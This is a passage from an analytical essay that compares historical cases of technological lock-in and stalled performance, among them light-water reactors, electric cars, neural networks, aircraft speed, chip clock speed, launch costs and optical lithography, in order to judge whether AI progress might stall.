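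Light water's lead then reinforced itself, because experience building plants made later ones cheaper. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and completing a second cut it by a further 4 per cent. Gains that shrink so fast would not by themselves keep a rival out for long. Regulation was probably a bigger barrier, since the American rules, which Lindberg describes as highly prescriptive, were developed around light-water reactors.

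Some evidence suggests that light-water reactors were worse than their rivals. Cowan cites operating records up to 1987, in which heavy-water reactors produced a larger share of their maximum output than light-water reactors did. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, despite their poor reputation, had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. Lindberg adds that light-water reactors use fuel inefficiently and leave waste that is hard to manage.

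The case has several weaknesses, some of which Cowan acknowledges. The operating records are not adjusted for differences in regulation, and when Cowan compares averages within countries, light water looks much better, though still behind heavy water. Early forecasts did not favour the rivals. A 1954 summary estimated that one form of light water would be cheapest, at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, with a fast breeder at 6.5, another form of light water at 6.8 and a sodium-graphite design at 10.3. Its author warned that even the widest of these differences might be within the margin of error. Cowan also defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the largest net benefits if it had been the sole survivor, and nobody can observe those benefits.

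The main objection comes from the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), in which an American expert committee compared ten advanced reactor designs. The committee ranked large and medium-sized light-water reactors highest, expected them to be the cheapest, and judged all types to be about equally safe. It conceded in a footnote that the country might end up locked in to light water for two decades or more as a result.

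The committee's reasoning doesn't refute Cowan, however. It gave the gas-cooled reactor low priority partly because America had long experience with light water, and a head start produces that kind of experience. Cowan asks which design would have been best after equal development. Even if the answer is not light water, light water could still have been the best purchase in 1992, which is what the committee was judging. The committee also put the remaining development cost of the gas-cooled design at about $1 billion. A government can afford that, but it is a lot to spend to find out whether a rival is any better.

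Light-water reactors have been dominant for about fifty years. The World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy* lists 438 operable reactors in October 2025. About 85 per cent are of the two main light-water types and 11 per cent use heavy water, while only two are fast reactors and one is a high-temperature gas reactor. Pressurised-water reactors became the leading type in the 1970s and their number is still growing, according to the association's *Global highlights for 2025*. RenewEconomy, a news site whose coverage is critical of nuclear power, found no reactors of the newer "Generation IV" types among those that started up or began construction in 2025.

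In March 2026 the American regulator, NRC (2026), approved a commercial sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming for TerraPower, the first approval of a commercial design other than light water in more than forty years. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reports that building started in April. Four microreactors in a government programme achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026), and World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that Oklo's test reactor in Texas did the same by early August. A chain reaction is an early step that light water's rivals had already reached by the 1950s, when they still lacked a record of cheap, reliable operation.

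Lindberg doubts that a crisis would help alternative reactors. Accidents and cost overruns have made governments and utilities turn away from nuclear power, but not towards other reactors. According to RenewEconomy, China added 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025 and about 275 gigawatts of solar in the first eleven months of that year, though solar panels produce much less electricity per gigawatt because the sun doesn't always shine. Electricity users could switch away from the locked-in technology without waiting for the nuclear industry to reform. A company that wanted a better AI system than the industry could build would have nothing else to switch to, unless human experts count.

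### Petrol and electric cars

Electric cars lost an early lead over petrol. American makers built about 4,200 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol. Electric cars were quiet and needed no hand crank, but their batteries were very heavy. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy, and a kilogram of lead-acid battery holds about 35. If an early petrol engine turned 20 per cent of that energy into motion and an electric motor turned 85 per cent, petrol delivered about 2,400 watt-hours per kilogram, roughly 80 times the battery's 30.

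Increasing returns then widened the gasoline car's lead. Ford's assembly line helped cut the price of a Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s, and filling stations and mechanics spread along with the cars. Cadillac introduced the electric starter in 1912, and as it replaced the hand crank, electric cars lost one of their main selling points.

Petrol cars then held almost the whole car market for about a century. Their best-known drawbacks, smog and dependence on imported oil, mostly affected society rather than the individual driver, so few buyers had a reason to switch. Engineers also reduced the smog by adding catalytic converters, without having to replace the engine. Petrol cars became faster, safer and cleaner throughout the period, so here too lock-in did not stop the technology from improving.

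In 1990 California tried to force a change by requiring that 2 per cent of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. General Motors brought out an electric car in 1996, at first with lead-acid batteries and a range of under 100 miles. The state weakened the rule, and the company withdrew the car. This suggests that a lack of coordination was not the main obstacle in the 1990s, because electric cars still could not compete after a regulator had imposed some coordination.

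The change was in the battery, and much of the money for it came from outside the car industry. Stanley Whittingham developed an early rechargeable lithium battery at the oil company Exxon in the 1970s. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable electronics in 1991, and buyers of phones and laptops then paid for years of improvement. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 small laptop-type cells. Modern cells store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, seven times as much as lead-acid batteries, and the price of a battery pack fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024.

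Governments, notably in Norway and China, subsidised early buyers of electric cars while costs were still falling. Adoption was also easier because the cars could use existing roads and charge from the existing grid. By 2024, more than one in five new cars worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid.

In a 1996 article on electric vehicles that Lindberg draws on, Robin Cowan and Staffan Hultén identify three ways out of lock-in: a crisis in the old technology, regulation, and niche markets where the new technology can mature. Electric cars needed regulation and niche markets, and the most important niche was in a different industry.

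How long the lock-in of gasoline cars lasted depends on when the better rival became available. Counted from 1900, it lasted more than a hundred years, but for most of that time no battery would have satisfied ordinary drivers. Counted from about 2010, when lithium packs were good enough but expensive, it lasted ten or fifteen years. The shorter estimate is too low if heavier investment in electric cars would have produced the lithium battery sooner.

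### Neural networks before and after 2012

AI has already been through a long period in which most researchers ignored the approach that later won. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

and 0 otherwise, and it learns by adjusting the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this kind cannot compute certain functions. The simplest example is "exactly one of the inputs is 1". Two zeros must give 0, so t cannot be negative. A single 1 must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be larger than t. But then their sum is also larger than t, and two ones wrongly give 1.

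A second layer of artificial neurons solves the problem, but Minsky and Papert suspected that this extension would be unproductive, and few people knew of a good way to train one. Money and students went mainly to symbolic AI, which reasons with rules that people write by hand. Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. In the 1990s, many researchers left the field again for statistical methods with firmer mathematical foundations.

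The turning point was an image-recognition contest in 2012. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, now known as AlexNet, failed to include the right label in its five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Within about two years nearly every leading entry was a neural network.

One reading is that the field had locked itself in. Paul Werbos described how to train networks by backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, twelve years before the method caught on. Networks were reading handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s, so researchers had a working example. If more of them had believed in networks, they would presumably also have been quicker to find the small improvements in training that helped AlexNet win.

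The other reading is that the approach could not have worked much earlier. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which two graphics chips completed in under a week. The fastest supercomputer of 1985, the Cray-2, could do at most 1.9 billion operations a second and would have needed more than eight years. The fastest machine of 1993 would have needed about three months of exclusive use. AlexNet also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which researchers could hardly have collected before the web.

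The second reading is more convincing for the 1970s and 1980s. It is weaker for the years just before 2012, because Nvidia released tools for general programming on its graphics chips in 2007 and the photograph collection appeared in 2009. Once both existed, the field took about three to five years to switch. If we also count some of the time lost after 1974, perhaps five to fifteen of the 43 years between 1969 and 2012 were lock-in in the strict sense, and the rest were spent waiting for a successor that wasn't ready. This estimate is rough because the computers and data might have arrived sooner if more people had wanted them for this purpose. The chips came from the video-game industry, an example of what Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery".

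The next change took far less time. By 2016 recurrent networks were the standard tool for language, and Google had just started using one for translation. Researchers had been adding attention to these networks since 2014, but the networks still had to process text one piece at a time. In June 2017 "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which used attention without recurrence. The larger version beat the best earlier results on English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both transformers, followed in 2018, and new recurrent language models soon became rare.

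Recurrent networks had tradition and a head start, but the transformer replaced them quickly because very little depended on them. The transformer used the same kind of data and ran on the same chips. It performed better from its first published test, so nobody had to subsidise it while it was worse, and each laboratory could adopt it without waiting for the others. A successor with the same advantages would probably spread just as fast. One that needed new chips, or that became good only after years of investment, would be in a position more like the electric car's.

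### The cases compared

| Established technology | Known limit | Better rival? | Time dominant | What kept it there | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Jamming, later typing speed | Slightly better at most | About 140 years | Retraining | Still dominant |
| Standard railway gauge | Room for larger engines | Probably, by a little | Nearly 200 years | Connecting lines, cost of conversion | Still dominant |
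| Small British coal wagons | High running costs | Yes | Over 30 years after the criticism of 1915 | Divided ownership, regulation | Nationalisation |
| Light-water reactors | Fuel use, waste | Disputed | About 50 years | Experience, regulation, cost of trials | Still dominant |
| Petrol cars | Smog, oil dependence | Not until lithium batteries were cheap | About 100 years | Cheap fuel and cars, poor batteries | Better batteries, subsidies, regulation |
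| Symbolic and statistical AI | Hand-written rules and features | Not until chips and data arrived | About 43 years | Weak computers, scarce data, scepticism | Graphics chips, labelled images |
| Recurrent networks | One piece of text at a time | Yes, from 2017 | A few years | Very little | The transformer |

The coal wagons are the only clear case in which a much better rival was delayed for more than twenty years. Light-water reactors may be another, if Cowan is right about the alternatives. The keyboard and the rail gauge have lasted longest, and in both cases the loss from keeping them has been too small to justify the cost of switching.

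These cases cannot show how common lock-in is, because people chose them for being striking. Cowan picked nuclear power to illustrate a theory, and QWERTY is famous because it looks odd. Hardly anyone writes the history of a technology that quickly gave way to a better one, so lock-in looks more common than it is. But historians can also miss cases of lock-in, because a rival that never attracted enough money to prove itself leaves little evidence.

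## Technologies whose performance stopped rising

Railways, petrol cars and light-water reactors all remained entrenched for decades, but trains and cars, at least, kept improving. In an AI stall, performance itself would stop rising. This has happened to several technologies, for largely unrelated reasons.

### Aircraft speed

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of progress that levelled off. In its account, three or four kinds of engine each improved until they reached their limits and a better kind replaced them. The last kind, ramjets, stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor. Most of this is right, but the engine that set the record was not a ramjet, and regulation had little to do with the record.

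| Engine | Aircraft | Year | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston and propeller | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 1939 | 755 |
| Turbojet | Gloster Meteor | 1945 | 976 |
| Turbojet | Lockheed SR-71 | 1976 | 3,530 |
| Rocket | North American X-15 | 1967 | 7,274 |
| Scramjet, no crew | NASA X-43A | 2004 | 10,870 |

Piston engines are a clear example of a technology near its limit. The fastest piston aircraft of 2017 was only 13 per cent faster than that of 1939, though by 2017 nobody who needed speed was using pistons. Turbojets raised the speed record from 1,323 km/h in 1955 to 3,332 km/h in 1965. The record rose only another 6 per cent over the next eleven years, and no crewed jet has officially gone faster in the fifty years since.

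A turbojet squeezes incoming air with a compressor, burns fuel in it, and uses some of the hot gas's energy to turn a turbine that drives the compressor. A ramjet has no compressor or turbine, because the aircraft's own speed compresses the air. The official record entry, FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists the SR-71 in the turbojet group, and Law (2013), in *SR-71 Propulsion System*, also calls its J58 engine a turbojet. The engine itself supplied 73 per cent of the thrust at Mach 2.2, but only 17 per cent at Mach 3.2 (3.2 times the speed of sound), when pressure in the air inlet supplied 54 per cent and the exhaust ejector 29 per cent. Some engineers class the SR-71 as a hybrid because it worked more like a ramjet as it sped up, though it still needed the turbojet to draw the air through.

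Heat is what limits a turbojet. When air slows down inside an inlet, its temperature in kelvins rises to

outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × Mach²)

At the SR-71's record altitude, the outside air is at about 221 kelvins, or −52°C. At Mach 3.3 the formula gives an air temperature of about 430°C, close to the 427°C that FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) reports for the record flight. The compressor then heated the air to about 760°C, according to Law, and the turbine could withstand about 1,090°C. That left some 330 degrees for the fuel to add. At Mach 5 the air would reach about 1,050°C before entering the compressor, so the fuel could add almost no heat with a turbine of that kind.

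This limit applies to turbojets and not to flight in general, as the last two rows of the table show. The X-43A was far from a usable aircraft, since a rocket carried it to its starting speed and its engine ran for only about ten seconds. Governments could have paid to develop the idea, but mostly they didn't. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and satellites increasingly took over their reconnaissance work.

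### Supersonic passengers

For airliners, regulation is a more plausible explanation. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States because of the sonic boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers then could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept, so the agency limited speed instead of noise. This removed most of the reward for designing a quieter supersonic aircraft. The FAA now proposes to replace the ban with a limit on the boom's pressure at the ground.

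Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that cruised at about Mach 2, nevertheless did badly commercially, even though it could legally fly supersonic over the Atlantic throughout its service. Fourteen went into service, and according to *Concorde History* the two governments recovered £278 million of the £654 million that the production aircraft had cost. Five found no buyers, so the governments sold them to British Airways and Air France for a token pound or franc each. CBS News' *Au Revoir, Concorde* reported that both airlines blamed falling passenger demand and rising maintenance costs when they announced Concorde's retirement in 2003.

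The Mercatus Center argues that the overland ban limits the market for new supersonic aircraft, and links this to the learning that comes from producing more of them. This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns, since the fourteen Concordes in service were too few for manufacturers to gain much of that learning. The ban may therefore have prevented a better successor to Concorde, even if it did not cause Concorde's failure. However, Congress had already stopped funding the American rival in 1971, two years before the ban.

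Airlines competed on price. New airliners burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger as those of the late 1960s, and many more people can afford to fly. But a flight from London to New York now takes about seven hours, twice as long as it did on Concorde.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's 386 chip of 1985 ran at up to 16 megahertz, or 16 million steps a second, and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, more than two hundred times as fast. Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz, whereas another nineteen years at the earlier pace would have brought clock speeds to about 900 gigahertz.

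The power that a chip turns into heat is roughly

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is a measure of how much charge each switch has to move. A faster clock also needs a higher voltage, so Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, put the increase in power at no less than the cube of clock speed. The 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 was rated at 115 watts. By the cube rule, the same chip at 10 gigahertz would have produced about 2,100 watts, as much as a large electric heater, from about one square centimetre of silicon.

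For decades chip makers had avoided this by shrinking the transistors. Smaller transistors have less capacitance and could once run at lower voltages, so a faster chip didn't have to be hotter. Voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to a little over 1 by 2004, then levelled off. A transistor that works at a very low voltage never switches off fully, so it leaks current all the time. At room temperature, ordinary transistors need at least 60 millivolts for every tenfold cut in that leakage, however well they are made.

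So designers put several processors, or cores, on a chip. Two cores at 80 per cent of full speed can do 1.6 times the work of one core at full speed, using about the same power (2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02 times as much). Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004, and by the following summer Intel and AMD were both selling dual-core desktop chips. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has more than 16,000 simple cores running at under 2 gigahertz.

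Not every program could take full advantage of multiple cores. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. This limit barely affects neural networks, and Seet and colleagues argue that parallel chips have influenced which kinds of machine learning people adopt. The plateau in clock speed thus helped bring about the approach AI now depends on.

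Lock-in to silicon may be part of the reason processor clock speeds stopped rising. Superconducting circuits have run at tens of gigahertz in laboratories since the 1990s, but they need cooling to near absolute zero and nobody can yet pack them densely. It was easier for the industry to add more cores to silicon chips, using the factories it already had. It is hard to know whether superconducting circuits would have done better with the same investment, just as it is for Cowan's neglected reactors.

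### The cost of reaching orbit

Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $18,500 on average between 1970 and 2000, with little change over the period. Some Soviet-built rockets were much cheaper. NASA's Space Shuttle cost far more, about $54,500 per kilogram, even though most of it was reusable. It needed months of skilled work between flights and flew only a few times a year. SpaceX's Falcon 9 later cut the cost to about $2,700 per kilogram.

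Most of the fall in price came before SpaceX learned to land and reuse its rockets, though reuse is the usual explanation. In 2013 the company advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $56.5 million with a capacity of 13,150 kilograms, or about $4,300 a kilogram. It first landed a booster in December 2015 and first reflew one in 2017. Jones's $2,700 is also a little low, because it is based on the price of a launch that recovers the booster but the larger payload that is possible only when the booster is discarded. With about 17 tonnes, a realistic payload when the booster has to fly back, the figure is about $3,600. Reuse has done more to lower SpaceX's own costs, which one of its directors put at $28 million a launch in 2020, and to increase the number of launches it can manage. Customers have benefited less, since no competitor has forced the price down.

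Propellant for a Falcon 9 launch costs well under $1 million, and the engines burn kerosene and liquid oxygen, as many rockets did in the 1960s, so physics was not what kept launches expensive. The way governments bought rockets may well have been. The American government commonly paid contractors their costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to cut those costs. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their launch businesses, leaving the Pentagon with a single supplier for its large satellites. That same year, NASA agreed to pay SpaceX fixed sums for reaching milestones instead. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9, which NASA later estimated would have cost about $4 billion under its traditional approach.

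Lock-in may not be the whole explanation. The government looked for alternatives, and spent about $1 billion on the X-33, a prototype for a reusable spaceplane, before cancelling it in 2001. There was also little demand for launches. Satellites often cost more than their launches, so owners cared more about reliability than price, and a reusable rocket saves money only if it flies often. SpaceX eventually supplied much of the demand itself by launching thousands of its own Starlink satellites.

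But the cheap expendable rocket of 2013 needed neither reuse nor Starlink, and its basic technology was decades old. If a company could have built something like it by the mid-1990s, procurement habits and the lack of a competitor delayed it by perhaps fifteen years. This delay is the best case for lock-in among these plateaus, and it ended when one large customer changed its contracts.

### The ceiling that kept receding

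Optical lithography, which manufacturers use to print circuits on chips, repeatedly passed the limits experts announced for it. Manufacturers coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, then shine light through a patterned mask and a lens to leave an image of the circuit in the resist. The smaller the features a machine can print, the more transistors fit on a chip.

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, studied the makers of these machines, drawing on interviews with more than a hundred people and data on every development project from 1962 to 1986. From 1977 onwards, experts confidently predicted that light would soon reach its limit. Their reasoning started from a standard formula in optics:

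smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the resist, the lens and how well the factory controls the process. Experts in the late 1970s took k₁ to be about 1, NA to be at most 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength to be about 240 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Those values give a minimum feature size of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Since X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, the experts expected one of them to take over before 1990.

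The limit on the lens came partly from a second formula. Wafers are never perfectly flat, so the image has to stay sharp over some distance above and below the surface, called the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength ÷ NA²

with k₂ about 0.5. A bigger lens prints finer features but loses depth of focus faster. Chip makers wanted a depth three times the size of the smallest feature. If we set the second expression equal to three times the first, the wavelength cancels out, and the largest usable NA is k₂ ÷ 3k₁, or 0.167. It looked like a law of nature.

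But all three numbers in the forecast, including the wavelength, could be improved. The NA of 0.167 was also about the highest that the mirror-based machines of the 1970s could reach, but a new type of machine used glass lenses, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon found ways to make these much larger. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the feature size, which raised the largest usable NA to 0.5. Better resists and process control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and to 0.5 or below in laboratories. Later machines also used a shorter wavelength, 193 nanometres.

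| Conditions | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses, less depth of focus | 240 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and control as well | 240 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Lens immersed in water, about 2010 | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

By the time Henderson was writing, the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected light to stop being the leading method within three or four years. Factories were still using light when they passed 0.2 microns around 1999. The formula does contain a real limit, since k₁ cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, but engineers got round it by printing one layer in several passes. In *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Flagello, who worked for Nikon, reports features one-twentieth of the wavelength across. That is about 0.01 microns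 (10 nanometres), roughly 150 times finer than the first forecast allowed. Flagello adds that "nobody predicted this", but Pease (2005) had written in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* that optical methods could reach 10 nanometres with enough computation.

### What happened to the rivals

Electron beams were always precise enough. Pease notes that researchers used them to draw lines under 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and to make a 10-nanometre feature three years later. But a beam draws a pattern bit by bit, whereas light prints a whole area at once, so electron beams came to be used for making the masks. IBM alone spent more than $1 billion on X-rays. X-ray masks were fragile and had to be the same size as the finished circuit, while optical masks could be five times larger. Powerful enough X-ray sources were also extremely expensive.

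The resolution that rivals had to match also kept getting finer. Henderson says the first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a rival had to print features of about 0.1 microns to be worth buying. *Limits of Lithography*, a Bell Labs paper of 2001, attributes the rivals' failure largely to the fact that improving optical machines a little further was always cheaper than replacing them. Pease's rule of thumb is that a newcomer has to be ten times better.

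In a sense, the chip industry was locked in to optical lithography, because that technology already had the accumulated experience, suppliers and trained users. But chip features kept shrinking, so the industry lost little by staying with it. Nobody has shown that X-rays would have been better after equal investment.

Pease also thought it irrational to keep working on 13-nanometre X-rays, now known as extreme ultraviolet light, and saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography within ten years. The forecast was correct. Extreme ultraviolet missed the chip generation its backers had first planned it for, around 2007, and entered mass production only around 2019. But abandoning it would have been a mistake, because the most advanced chips, including those for AI, now depend on it. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.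 In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which would all need the machines, bought shares in their Dutch developer, ASML, and helped pay for the research. An industry heavily committed to the old technology thus financed its replacement years before the old technology reached its limits, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would have predicted.

Henderson chose lithography because its survival was surprising, so the case doesn't show that predicted ceilings are usually wrong. Experts can also overestimate how far a technology will improve. When Intel launched the Pentium 4 in 2000, it expected the design to reach 10 gigahertz, but it never did.

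### Two tests for a claimed ceiling

A plateau matters less if progress continued on another measure that serves the same purpose. Some measure is nearly always improving, so improvement on an unrelated one is not informative. Clock speed was only a means of getting more calculation done, and the amount of calculation per chip kept rising with the move to many cores, so the plateau was harmless for most purposes. Air travel is a less clear case, because cheaper tickets are a real gain but don't shorten the trip. For AI, falling prices for the same answers would be like cheaper airline tickets. If a model's raw prediction error stopped falling but it went on solving harder problems, that would be more like the move to many cores.

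The other test is whether the stated limit comes from the technology itself or from the parts and habits around it. One way to apply it is to write the limit out, as the lithographers did, and ask who could change each number. The 60 millivolts of a transistor follow from the physics of the device. The heat a turbine can withstand depends on its metal and cooling, but every turbojet needs a turbine. The lithographers' 0.167 came from a type of machine and a customer requirement, and both changed within about a decade.

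This test is harder to apply in advance than it looks. Henderson argues that the forecasts were wrong because, after years of small improvements, people no longer noticed the assumptions they relied on and mistook current performance for an absolute limit. Such a mistake can also be self-fulfilling. If the industry had believed its own forecasts enough to stop paying for better lenses, optical lithography might well have stopped improving near 1.44 microns, and the formula would have seemed to explain why.

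## How long pauses last across many technologies

Estimating how often technologies stand still for twenty years requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its striking cases. Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis picked markets first and then recorded the performance of each major technology in them. In 2005 they published results for 14 technologies in four markets. The technologies typically stood still for long periods and then jumped, often more than once. This pattern differs from the textbook S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit.

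*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) extended the sample to 36 technologies in seven markets and found the same pattern. Gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through a gas, stagnated for almost twenty years. Meanwhile, rival arc-discharge lamps improved every few years and overtook them. Then gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and regained the lead. Even fifteen years of stagnation did not mean the technology was finished, and buyers who wanted the most efficient lamp could use the rival in the meantime.

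Sood and Tellis note that incandescent bulbs continued to dominate sales after other technologies had surpassed them in efficiency. That might be lock-in, or buyers might just have liked cheap bulbs.

### Steps and waits

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues built a forecasting model from the pattern. Their data cover 804 technology-years across 25 technologies in six markets (lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries). For each technology, they recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, using the measure buyers cared about most, such as lumens per watt for lamps. A step is an improvement of any size in that best performance, and a wait is the time between steps.

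One half of the model predicts the next wait and the other half predicts the size of the next step. Leaving out adjustments for things like the number of competitors, the prediction for the wait comes to

next wait ≈ (c + total of past waits) ÷ (d + number of past waits)

where c and d are constants fitted to all the technologies together. A brand-new technology gets the general average, c ÷ d, and one with a long record gets roughly its own average.

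To test the model, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of each technology's record and tried to predict them with nine methods. These are some of the median errors, on a logarithmic scale and without the adjustments:

| Method | Path it assumes | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | Flat periods and jumps | 0.20 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 |
| Exponential, as in Moore's law | Steady percentage growth | 0.45 |

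The adjustments cut the step-and-wait error to 0.13. More surprisingly, assuming no change for five years (second row) gave a smaller median error than any of the smooth curves. The step-and-wait model's median error was zero in the first two test years, presumably because at least half the technologies hadn't improved at all. A flat year or two is therefore only weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling.

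The waits vary a lot between technologies. Here the average steps are converted from logarithms into ordinary gains:

| Technology | Average wait (years) | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 | 12% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 14.0 | 31% |
| Optical storage | 10.8 | 3.6-fold |
| LED lamps | 3.6 | 40% |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 | 65% |
| Magnetic storage | 1.3 | 42% |

The median technology of the 25 has an average pause of 4.5 years. Four technologies, three of them lamps, average more than ten years, and none averages as much as twenty. Individual pauses can still be that long. If pauses end at random, with the same chance each year, a given pause has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding twenty years in a technology that averages 4.5, and about a 24 per cent chance in gas discharge.

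These figures probably make long stalls look rarer than they are. The data end in 2009, and three of the technologies arrived in 2002 or later, too late for a long wait to appear. The definition of a step also counts small improvements. Incandescent lamps improved by 12 per cent every twenty years or so, and most people would say AI had stalled if it advanced at that pace.

Newer technologies had shorter waits between improvements, and the improvements were bigger. Where more technologies competed in a market, the waits were longer and the improvements smaller, which fits the idea that rivals divide up a limited supply of money and researchers. Sood and colleagues had no data on research spending, so they couldn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, a field that concentrates on one approach may improve faster, at least until that approach reaches its limits.

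### Waiting for a different technology

The same data include the year each technology entered its market, and the gaps between those years are much longer than the waits. Lighting, for example, got new technologies in 1879, 1908, 1932, 1965 and 1989. The median of the 19 gaps across all six markets is twenty years. The first rival to a market's original technology took between 15 and 58 years to appear.

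New technologies also weren't necessarily better than the old ones when they arrived. LCD monitors date from 1967 but didn't beat the older cathode-ray tubes on resolution until 1996. They then fell behind again before taking a permanent lead in 2001. In the meantime, cathode-ray tubes improved every 3.6 years on average. These markets usually relied on one technology for decades without a plateau lasting nearly that long.

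How far this applies to AI depends on what counts as a new technology. Sood and Tellis count a technology as new only if it uses a different scientific principle, so LEDs qualify, but compact fluorescent bulbs are only a new design of an old technology. By that standard, replacing the transformer with another kind of neural network looks more like a redesign, so the short waits are the better guide. Giving up neural networks altogether would be more like the move from hot filaments to LEDs.

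### Falling costs and sudden leaps

Larger data sets exist for costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assembled records for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, and modelled each as a random walk with a trend:

log cost next year = log cost this year + trend + random shock

They then made about 6,400 forecasts starting from past dates, estimating each trend from the previous five yearly changes and projecting it up to twenty years ahead. Trends sometimes broke, but not so often or so badly that forecasting became useless.

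That is reassuring only about technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond first dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. Among the 23 with at least twenty years of data, they dropped seven, or 30 per cent. Five of the seven are crops or fuels, such as maize and crude oil, whose costs depend heavily on land and deposits. The other two are gas cookers and nuclear electricity. Light-water reactors stayed dominant while the cost of American nuclear power generally rose, by a factor of two or three.

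Costs are also less relevant to a stall than the best performance achieved.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, looks at sudden jumps in progress, the opposite of pauses. It covers 38 trends and measures each jump by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, it delivered at once. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century's worth. Jumps that large occurred about once per thousand years per trend, so a given trend has roughly a 2 per cent chance of one in any twenty years. Even that is probably too high, since the group picked trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps. Using a less selective list of 50 technologies, *a prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 and estimated that only about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

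So we shouldn't count on a giant leap to end a plateau, but progress may resume without one. By AI Impacts' measure, even AlexNet, the network that led image recognition to switch to deep learning, was not a jump of more than ten years of progress, though the comparison rests on only two years of earlier contest results.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes some very long pauses. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Its owners never filled its holds. In both cases, a lack of reasons to go further seems a better explanation than a lack of ability.

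Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a better parallel for a supposed hard limit. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins. That limit stood for thirty years, until they found a material in 1987 that superconducts at over 90 kelvins. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year before the discovery, and it rose by 5.7 kelvins a year afterwards.

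### A rule for trends nobody understands

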